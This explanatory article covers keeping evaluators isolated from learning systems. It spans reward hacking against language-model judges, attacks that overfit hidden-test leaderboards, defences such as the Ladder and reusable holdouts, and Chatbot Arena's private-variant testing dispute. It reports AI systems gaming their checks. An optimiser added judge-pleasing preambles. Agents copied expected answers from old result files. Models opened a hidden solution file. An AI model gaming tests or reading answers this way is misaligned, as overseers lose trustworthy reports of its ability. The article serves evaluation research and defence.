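# Keeping evaluators separate from the systems that learn from their results

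## What it means to isolate an evaluator

Evaluator isolation means limiting what an AI system, and the people or programs that improve it, can learn about or change in the test that measures it. Developers measure large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it) with question sets, software tests, human raters and, increasingly, other language models that act as judges. They use the results both to see how good a system is and to decide what to change in it. A higher score after such a change may mean that the system has become better at the task, or only that it fits the test more closely.

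*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an instance from a contract-review system. A language model read contract clauses, flagged those that broke a policy and explained why. A judge, also a language model, compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer, then passed or failed it. An optimiser, a third model, kept rewriting the reviewing model's prompt (its standing written instructions) to raise the pass rate. One rewrite made the reviewing model wrap every explanation in a fixed preamble full of terms that made the judge more likely to pass it. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model's precision at finding defects did not change.

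This is one engineer's account of a private system that outsiders cannot rerun. The pass rates come from single runs, and the suites with this kind of scoring had fewer than twenty cases each. On a suite of 17, about ten changed verdicts would account for the whole rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a later framework paper, reuses the case as an illustration and adds no new experiment with language models. The example is useful mainly because the mechanism is so easy to see.

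The *evaluator* is whatever produces the verdict or score, here the judge model. The *learner* is whatever changes in response to results. In the contract system, the learner was the prompt and the optimiser that revised it, but it can also be a model in training or a development team choosing between versions. The *boundary* is the set of rules for what information may pass between evaluator and learner in each direction. A *channel* is any route by which information about the evaluation reaches the learner, intended or not, while *feedback* is only what the evaluator deliberately returns. The *proxy* is the score that the learner optimises, as distinct from the quality it stands for. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy by exploiting its errors without doing the intended task better. A *holdout* is test material that developers keep from the learner so that it can give independent evidence.

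### Quality and its proxy

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the limited coverage of the examples used to build an evaluator. The evaluator tracks quality fairly well on outputs that resemble those examples, but strong optimisation pushes the system towards outputs that don't, where superficial features dominate the score. Wahi's framework paper adds that an evaluator can be badly wrong even about ordinary outputs, in which case the system can exploit the errors by changing its outputs only slightly.

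The formal picture needs two averages. Let x be a task, y the system's output, and π the system's current way of turning tasks into outputs. R(x, y) is the reward the output deserves and R̂(x, y) the reward the evaluator gives it. Then

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] and Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)],

where E denotes the average over tasks and outputs. J is true quality and Ĵ is the proxy. The telltale event, between one step t of optimisation and the next, is

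Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) while J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ).

In reward hacking, the score goes up while the work gets worse. Wahi does not offer this as a full definition, and it does not cover the contract case, where Ĵ rose while precision stayed flat. The *proxy gap* is the difference g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π). (Wang and colleagues subtract Ĵ from J, so their gap has the opposite sign.) A large gap can be harmless. An evaluator that adds the same bonus to every output overstates quality but still ranks every output correctly, so optimising against it does not make the work worse.

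Nobody observes J directly, so developers estimate it with expert review or separately written tests, which have errors of their own. They need a second measurement that the learner has not already adapted to, because real and hacked improvements look alike on the first.

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that a benchmark can change how researchers define the capability it is meant to measure. They come to treat the score as the capability, build systems for it, and end up adopting the benchmark's definition. Goodhart's law, by contrast, describes a proxy that fails to track a stable target. Kalaitzidis's argument is conceptual and rests on one worked audit of a research proposal. If it is right, a perfectly sealed test can still mislead, because keeping the questions secret does not show that they were the right ones.

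### How a score steers a system

None of this requires an intention to cheat. Wahi distinguishes three ways a score changes what a system does: through the model's weights, selection, and persistent text.

In reinforcement learning, the training program makes high-scoring outputs more probable, regardless of why they scored well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Judges using the rubric rated the trained model above the model it started from, but judges of the same class that compared the answers without the rubric preferred the starting model. The problem remained even when the judges applied the rubric correctly, because a rubric that omits relevance or concision does not reward a model for preserving them.

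Selection leaves the model as it is. The simplest form, best-of-n, draws n candidate outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Wahi's framework paper works through a toy model with five possible outputs, in which the evaluator gives its highest scores to two rare outputs of low quality. The probabilities and rewards in the paper yield these averages:

| Candidates drawn (n) | Proxy score Ĵ | True quality J |
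|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 |

With up to eight candidates, selection works as its designer intends. With more, the overrated outputs appear often enough to be selected, and by a hundred candidates quality has fallen below its starting point even though the score is still rising. With another proxy in the same toy model, one that overrates the most common output, quality falls from the start.

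Selection among versions of a system works in the same way. Wahi describes an early prototype in which an optimiser was tuning a judge to rate code from 1 to 5 as human experts did. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the harness (the software that runs the test and collects the output) silently filled in a 3 every time. These 3s were closer on average to the human ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The selection step therefore promoted the prompt with the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the problem.

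Persistent text covers instructions, worked examples and notes that a system carries from one task to the next. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the loop used by GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser. GEPA runs the current prompt on sample tasks and gives a second model a written account of what went wrong. That model proposes a new prompt, which GEPA scores and keeps if it does better. Text has the advantage of being readable. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA in environments with exploitable reward functions and found that the resulting prompts described the exploits quite intelligibly, so a developer could then delete those descriptions.

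*SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues in which agents repeatedly revised code to improve a measured score. On KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, 73.8% of the optimisations raised this proxy score without a gain on the real task. On ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design, the figure was 46.8%. Such rates depend heavily on how crude the proxy is and do not carry over to other tests.

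Freezing a model does not stop a system from adapting, because two of the three routes do not change the weights. A frozen model still responds to its input, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that when the parameters are fixed, all adaptation has to come from the input. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the parts that can change around a frozen model, including prompts, stored memories and the set of tools.

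Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found reward hacking within a single conversation. One copy of GPT-3.5 revised college application essays over five rounds, while another scored them and gave advice. The judge's scores rose well above those of human annotators, whose scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect. Both models are now old, but Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found something comparable in newer ones. Their models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. The solution was in a hidden file that they could open, and three of the five models did so in at least some runs. They often needed several games to discover the file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. An independent, constant chance of looking in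 each game would not produce this pattern, and the weights were fixed, so the change in behavior must have come from the record of earlier games.

### What feedback gives away

A learner can only fit itself to what reaches it. Feedback runs from silence to full disclosure, roughly in this order:

| What reaches the learner | What the learner can get from it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No information about the test, and no correction |
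| One final score | Overall standing |
| Repeated scores | Which changes helped and, with small enough changes, which single answers were right |
| Per-item results | Where it fails |
| Critiques | Why it fails, and what the evaluator likes |
| The scoring code | The exact rule, including its bugs |
| The answers | A full score without the ability |

Isolating an evaluator can prevent people from correcting its errors. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of how well language models follow professional codes of ethics, froze its judge before anyone collected the human labels for checking it. The labels therefore couldn't influence the judge, and any error in its frozen prompt would persist to the end of the study.

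A single score reveals very little. On a test of 100 questions, the number of correct answers can take 101 values, which is less than seven bits of information, while a list of right and wrong answers can carry up to 100 bits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that a single number gives the learner one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is. The paper counts this as a defect because every aspect of quality outside that dimension goes uncontrolled, but the same limit helps protect a test. Both effects explain why developers often give a learner rich feedback on training tasks and almost none on the holdout.

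The order in the table is not strict. Several hundred scores can disclose more than a single vague critique does, which is why operators of hidden tests limit submissions. A particular weakness of critiques is that a revision may pass merely because it suits the reviewer, not because it is better. Wahi's own design has this weakness, as Wahi admits, because a reviewing model returns its objections and the optimiser may try up to three times.

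How to detect the learner's advantage depends on whether it has learned the answers or how the scoring works. In early runs on a suite of 47 contract cases, Wahi's agents found old result files that contained the expected answers, copied them out and scored 100%, compared with 68.1% for the same system without access to the files. Fresh questions would have exposed this at once. In the vocabulary trick, the learner had picked up how the scoring worked, and the preamble suits any contract that the same judge reads, so fresh questions would not have exposed it and detecting it takes a different evaluator.

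A learner may also alter the scorer itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes exploiting the gap between a score and its purpose from interfering with the measurement, and Wang and colleagues give rewriting the tests as an example of interference. New questions and a second judge don't help if the learner can edit those too, so the remedy is to deny it write access.

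### The boundary as a limit on information

Computer security has a precise notion for a boundary that lets nothing through. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced *noninterference*. In the wording of SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other sees afterwards. For a program with a secret input h and a public input l, the condition is that the public output stays the same when h changes and l does not:

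O(h, l) = O(h′, l) for all h, h′ and l.

In evaluation, h is the hidden test and O is everything the learner observes. If the operator secretly swaps the test for another and anything on the learner's side changes as a result, information has passed from the evaluator to the learner.

The condition covers more than copied answers. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) distinguishes explicit flow, in which a program copies secret data to its output, from implicit flow, in which the secret only affects what the program does. A test run that stops at the first wrong answer has implicit flow because its running time depends on the answers. Enough such observations can reveal the whole secret, even if each one reveals little.

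Taken literally, noninterference also forbids the evaluator from returning a score. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) similarly judges full noninterference too restrictive for agents that must read private data and then act. It instead blocks direct copying and accepts some leakage through the agent's decisions. *AgentSecBench* (2026) considers a refinement in which the designer specifies which information flows are permitted. An evaluator that gives any feedback needs a similar specification of what it may return, how often and to whom. The learner, in turn, should affect the evaluator only through the work it submits.

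On this view, where the components run is secondary. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes an evaluator that runs as a separate process on its own schedule and never reads the agent's transcript. That protects the evaluator from the agent's account of its own work. But each rejection becomes a document that the agent must read before its next attempt, so information flows back to the learner by design. Pan and colleagues' essay experiment also supports this view. The same model always served as author and judge, yet with GPT-3.5 the clear gap between judge and human scores appeared only when author and judge had seen the same number of earlier drafts. The sample was only 23 starting essays, but the result suggests that shared weights alone did not produce the gap.

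People can also carry information from the evaluator to the system. If a team keeps whichever version does best on a holdout, the holdout has shaped the system even though no program ever read it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that results that guide later proposals become part of the learning, and that a final report needs separately protected evidence.

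A score can also mislead when the boundary works as designed. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) describes a system that writes and revises skills for an AI agent. The software that coordinates the run never sends held-out attempts or their scores to the machine that revises the skills, so the system can't get its score by reading the held-out answers. But this separation does not correct a faulty grader, which can still lead the optimiser to revise the skills in ways the user did not intend, so the grader needs checking before the run begins.

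## Leaderboards with a hidden test set: how much a score gives away

In a machine learning competition, the organiser usually gives entrants the test questions but keeps the answers. Entrants submit their own answers, receive a score for each submission, and appear on a leaderboard that ranks teams by their best score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, splits the hidden answers into two parts. Kaggle uses one part to calculate scores for the public leaderboard, which entrants see during the competition, and the other for the private leaderboard, which determines the final ranking. It also limits how often a team may submit.

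These precautions exist because entrants can fit a system to a test using only the scores, without seeing any answers. This is called *adaptive overfitting*. Each new submission depends on the scores of earlier ones, so the test no longer gives independent evidence about that submission.

### Scoring well by guessing

Blum and Hardt demonstrated the problem with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has n yes/no questions. The attacker does the following:

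1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep each list that scored at least half, and discard the others.
3. Answer each question the way most of the remaining lists answer it, and submit the result.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives code for a stronger version. The code reverses all the answers in a list that scored below half, instead of discarding the list, so 48% right becomes 52% right.

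The size of the gain in this stronger version follows from a short calculation. A random list gets about n/2 answers right, but chance moves it away from n/2 by √(n/(2π)) on average, which is 12.6 answers for n = 1,000. After the reversals, all of these deviations are in the attacker's favour. A single answer from one of the lists is therefore right with probability

1/2 + 1/√(2πn),

or about 51.3% for n = 1,000. Now take one question and let the k lists vote on it, counting +1 for a right vote and −1 for a wrong one. The total is k√(2/(πn)) on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right when the total is positive. For large k, the probability of this, and so the expected score on the leaderboard, is approximately

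Φ(k√(2/(πn)) / √k) = Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With 1,000 questions, 100 submissions bring the leaderboard score to about 60%, and 400 bring it to about 69%. On new questions the attacker still gets 50%, because the answers there are coin flips. The original version discards the low-scoring lists, so the vote uses half as many, and the same calculation gives about 57% and 64%.

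Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score rose well above chance, while the final submission stayed at chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle's practice of rounding scores to five decimal places did not prevent the attack, which works as long as the rounding error is no larger than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for n = 4,000 answers. Hardt's version needs only one bit per submission, namely whether the score was above or below half.

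### Counting the bits

The same way of counting gives a general limit on overfitting. Suppose that everything the developers learn from the test amounts to b bits. There are then at most 2ᵇ possible sequences of feedback, so a given way of responding to feedback can lead to at most 2ᵇ final systems. For any single system chosen without reference to the test, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that its score exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε to exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the 2ᵇ systems is at most 2ᵇ times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives

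ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final system's score overstates its accuracy by no more than ε. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used this kind of argument to give guarantees for adaptive analysis. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state a version that limits errors in both directions. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives these maximum overstatements, in percentage points:

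| Feedback (b bits) | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 60 | 19 | 6 |
| 400 | no useful limit | 37 | 12 |

The zero-bit row shows ordinary sampling error. An exact score on 1,000 questions carries just under ten bits, so the 20-bit row corresponds to about two such scores.

The formula also explains why the attack gains so much from combining its submissions. An entrant who submits 400 fixed lists and publishes the best one uses less than nine bits, enough to choose one list out of 400, so the limit on the gain is about 7 points. The majority vote uses all 400 bits, which raises the limit to 37 points, and its actual gain is 19.

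The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The test questions are independent random draws from the population that the claim is about. The bound does not cover other kinds of question.
- Each question earns between 0 and 1, and the score is the average.
- The training data and any random choices in development are independent of the test. A model that memorised test questions during training has a channel that b does not count.
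- The developers fix b in advance, and it covers every use of the test, including private tests of model versions that they never release.

With twenty bits of feedback, a score on 1,000 questions can overstate performance by at most 9 points, and most ways of using those bits would overstate it by much less.

### Releasing a score only for a clear improvement

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a different rule for answering submissions, which they call the Ladder. It works with error rates, so lower is better, and the organiser chooses a step size η in advance:

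1. Start with no record.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If this is lower than the current record by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it, and make it the new record.
4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

An entrant whose submission fails to beat the record by the margin η learns only that it failed. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the record can fall by η only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. A list of which submissions set records, and what those records were, is enough to reconstruct everything the entrants saw. The number of bits in this list grows with 1/η but only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

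Choosing η involves a trade-off, because a large step leaks less but makes the published record coarser. With a suitable choice, the Ladder's error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Error here means the largest difference, at any point in the competition, between the published record and the true error rate of the best submission so far. On an ordinary leaderboard, this error can grow as √(k/n). No rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n), even if entrants choose all their submissions in advance.

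The Ladder achieves this by tracking only the best submission, whereas a normal leaderboard tries to score every submission accurately. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions.

Since a good η is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring a new submission to beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference between the two. In their simulations, this version limited the attack's bias to roughly what one would expect from picking the best of k random lists. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, the rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's. The Ladder therefore did the entrants little harm there, but that competition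 had shown little overfitting to begin with.

On a small test, a persistent attacker can still overfit the Ladder. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 cases with 1,000 variables, none of them really connected to the outcome. The leaderboard score used about a third of the cases. Their attacker submitted one model for each variable and kept the variable from the last submission to set a record. The attacker then tried adding each remaining variable to the model, and repeated this for ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions. The published error fell to about 0.4, although the expected error on fresh cases was close to 1. With some forty cases in the leaderboard, the Ladder's general guarantee would be too weak to rule this out. Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed publishing an average over random resamplings of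 the test data instead of the score, which makes it harder to see which variable helped.

Hardt's Shaky Ladder (2017) also uses randomness, adding noise both to the comparison with the record and to any score it publishes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this reduces the guaranteed error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). A test set ten times as large then cuts that error by a factor of 2.5, compared with 2.2 for the original Ladder. The improvement depends on the noise, because Hardt proved that no rule can do better than n^(−1/3) if the scores it publishes stay very close to the measured ones.

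His proof uses an attack that shifts each submission's error rate by a chosen amount, so the attacker can keep setting records and receiving feedback. In theory this requires knowing the population the questions come from, but Hardt suggests that in practice an attacker could produce the shifts with some easy questions whose answers they are nearly certain of. In simulation, noise with about three times the spread of a random list's score mostly neutralised the majority vote. On 1,000 yes/no questions, the spread of that noise is nearly 5 percentage points, enough to hide many real improvements.

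### The reusable holdout

The Ladder suits a competition with a single ranking. A data analyst may instead want to check many separate findings against the same holdout, such as whether each of a hundred variables predicts a disease. Dwork and colleagues designed the *reusable holdout* for this purpose, with an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program, which handles each query as follows:

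1. Compute the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some noise, return the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout answer with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget of such answers.

When the finding holds up, the program returns the result the analyst already had from the training data, so the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. The program gives details about the holdout only when the analyst has overfitted the training data, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask a great many questions before the budget runs out.

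In *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting*, Feldman (2015) reduces the method to revealing nothing about the holdout during validation and adding a little noise to each result. The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any one holdout item barely changes the probability of any answer. This is similar to noninterference but weaker, because noninterference would allow no change at all. The guarantee holds for any analyst, even one trying to overfit, as long as the holdout can be accessed only through the program.

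### Re-testing ImageNet and Kaggle

By the mid-2010s, researchers had published thousands of results on a few image benchmarks, often after tuning their systems on the same test data. In theory, this could have caused severe overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) checked for it by following the original collection procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten. Existing models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the original test set, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet images, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026).

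A drop alone does not prove adaptive overfitting, because the new images may have been harder. Overfitting should have lowered scores most for the models that did best on the old test, because they were generally newer and their designers had had more time to adapt to it. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reports that models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, with the results falling close to a straight line. On CIFAR-10 the drop even shrank as accuracy on the old test rose. The usual conclusion is that a difference between the old and new images caused most of the drop.

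Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made a cleaner comparison, because Kaggle's public and private leaderboards score the same submissions on two parts of one dataset. They examined over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the public ranking as a remarkably good indicator of the private one. But Kaggle entrants know that the private leaderboard decides the winner, so they have a reason not to chase the public score, unlike a company that advertises its public score.

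Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difference between theory and practice:

- Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.
- Hardt and Recht point to the similarity of models. Different models tend to get the same easy examples right, and a better model rarely fails where a worse one succeeds. Practical development therefore explores far fewer patterns of answers than the random lists in the attack.
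- A test with many possible answers per question is harder to exploit than one with two. Bertran and colleagues attribute this result to a 2019 paper by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of choosing a model's training settings (its hyperparameters) on the test set, a common habit. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run they drew 30 random settings, trained a model with each, and compared the model that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on all five benchmarks, and the inflation was statistically significant. But on CIFAR-10, both methods chose the same settings in almost half of the runs. For most of the architectures they report on, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking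 of architectures barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set, although a model tuned that way still has an unfair advantage over one that was not.

The harm may have been small because the search used so little information from the scores. Choosing one of 30 settings takes less than five bits, and the settings were random, so earlier scores did not influence which ones came next. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a limited search, but it does not settle what happens after hundreds of rounds in which each attempt builds on the last.

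### Automated submitters and language model benchmarks

Bertran and colleagues studied such longer searches with research agents built on Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. The agents wrote training code, trained models, received a validation score, and decided what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds. The eight tasks included census data, image classification and language modelling. On all eight, scores on a separate holdout that the agents never saw closely followed the validation scores, so ordinary feedback produced no visible overfitting.

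The paper's explanation is that successful strategies are short. In its experiment, one model summarised a strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fresh agent received the summary and the training data. The fresh agent matched the original agent's validation performance to within 5% at 38 of 41 points where the original had set a new record. Under the bit bound, a strategy that fits into so few tokens can't carry much information about particular test items.

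The experimenters also replaced the score with a single bit that told the agent whether its model had set a new record. These agents did as well on the holdout as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. Each run was limited to 50 submissions and seven records, which allows about 14 million possible sequences of feedback up to the seventh record, or just under 24 bits. For 5,000 validation items, the two-sided bound on the error is then 4.7 points. A sharper formula for classification tasks gives bounds between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the measured gaps were at most 1.9.

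The same agents readily overfitted once they could read the validation data. The experimenters told them to maximise validation performance at all costs, and for several tasks made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on validation examples. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, so failure to reproduce could serve as a warning sign of overfitting. They also failed to reproduce the results at six of the other 64 checkpoints.

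These agents were trying to build good models, and when they cheated, they had access to the data itself. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested what a deliberate attacker could do with scores alone on language model benchmarks. They adapted the majority vote so that each submission was a *router*, a rule that randomly assigned each question to one of two existing models. A final router took a majority vote among the routers that looked promising from the feedback. The attack did not require running the models, because the benchmarks' published records already contained their results for each question.

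Most language model benchmarks combine several tasks, and this weakens the Ladder. Suppose three systems are tested on two tasks, and their error rates are 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each is the best under some weighting of the tasks, so a leaderboard that supports all weightings has to acknowledge three leaders. With more tasks, many more submissions can set a record under some weighting, and every record releases information. Allouah and Duchi prove that for a fixed number of tasks, the necessary test size still grows only with log k. Once the number of tasks reaches the order of log k, the worst-case size grows with √k, as it does when the organiser has to score every submission accurately.

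In their experiments, one form of feedback revealed an overall score only when it set a new record. The other revealed a submission's results on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The table gives the share of 250 trials in which the final router ranked first on the reused test questions but not on held-out ones:

| Benchmark | Overall record only | Results on every task |
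|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attack needed 2,048 submissions to reach these rates on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, more than a leaderboard with a submission limit would normally accept from one team. Allouah and Duchi present the attack as proof of a vulnerability and leave open how often it affects ordinary development.

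Requiring a margin of improvement, like the Ladder's, reduced false winners. When Allouah and Duchi required each release on HELM Capabilities to improve on earlier submissions by more than half a percentage point, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with overall scores but only to 66.8% with results for every task. Larger margins reduced the rates further, but they can also prevent genuine improvements from being released.

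## Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath: developers with privileged access to a benchmark

When a company uses test results to decide which version of a language model to release, the company is the learner. The attacks in the previous section assume that an entrant gets only scores from the organiser. Benchmark operators have given some companies more than scores, including private trial runs, users' questions and, in one case, the answers.

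### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site has no answer key to leak, and visitors keep asking new questions, so in principle it should be hard to overfit.

The operators turn votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

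πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and the software can rank two models that were never compared directly through opponents they share. The published scores use a logarithmic scale like chess ratings, on which a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 17-point lead means an expected win rate of 52%, and a 100-point lead means 64%.

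The method assumes that the votes behind a rating are a fair sample of the model's results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that private testing broke this assumption. They combined records of 2 million votes with data on 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. In this sample, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 private variants on the site's leaderboard for image tasks.

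### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer that tests many variants privately can release the one with the highest rating and keep quiet about the others. This inflates the rating even if the variants are equally good. Suppose N variants all have a true rating of 1200, and each receives n votes against opponents of the same strength. Ignoring ties, the standard error of each measured rating is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The highest of N such ratings exceeds 1200 by the following averages:

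| Variants tested (N) | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

In its reply to the paper, Arena estimated a similar gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, attributes the difference to the simulated variants having different true ratings. Much of the simulated gain came from finding a variant that voters really did prefer, and the size of the gain depended on how much the simulation assumed those ratings varied.

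To extend the example, suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest measured rating is then about 42 points above the average variant, of which about 38 points are real and 4 are luck. Arena sees no problem with the 38 points, because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. But those points are real only in the sense that more Arena votes would confirm them. If voters reward a chatty style, developers will end up choosing the chattiest variant, and more votes from the same site won't show whether it is better at anything else.

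Arena also argues that the luck disappears as new votes arrive after release, which is true but happens gradually. If the operators pool old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones leaves 60% of the original inflation, or about 8 of the 13 points for 27 equal variants.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, as expected from sampling noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes the best of several ratings benefits from this noise.

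The two sides also dispute whether the practice was secret. Under its March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, could test unreleased models anonymously and share the results privately with the developer. Arena cites this policy and says that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants of a model, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear about this.

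Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper discloses that many of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count four private Cohere variants on the main leaderboard in that period and say they submitted those four for the study.

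### Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in second place. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says this confused users, because the model didn't seem that good to them. One likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one it had released.

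In a statement that the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the version's head-to-head results, said they would add the released version to the leaderboard, and changed their policy. The main problem was that the rating was for an experimental version, a different model from the one Meta released. More votes would have made the rating more precise but would not have fixed this.

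When Singh and colleagues published their paper a few weeks later, Arena responded that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This answer disappointed Willison, because a developer can still test dozens of variants and release only the one with the highest score.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, address part of the problem. If a score rests on votes cast before the model's release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. But developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw them. Their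 paper had called for Arena to publish every result permanently and set a fixed limit on simultaneous private tests, for example three per developer.

### Votes and questions as training data

Private testing also gives a developer data. A developer that serves its model through its own interface can collect every question visitors ask the model in battles. A developer whose model ran on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or request a 20% sample. When Singh and colleagues increased their own private variants from one to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

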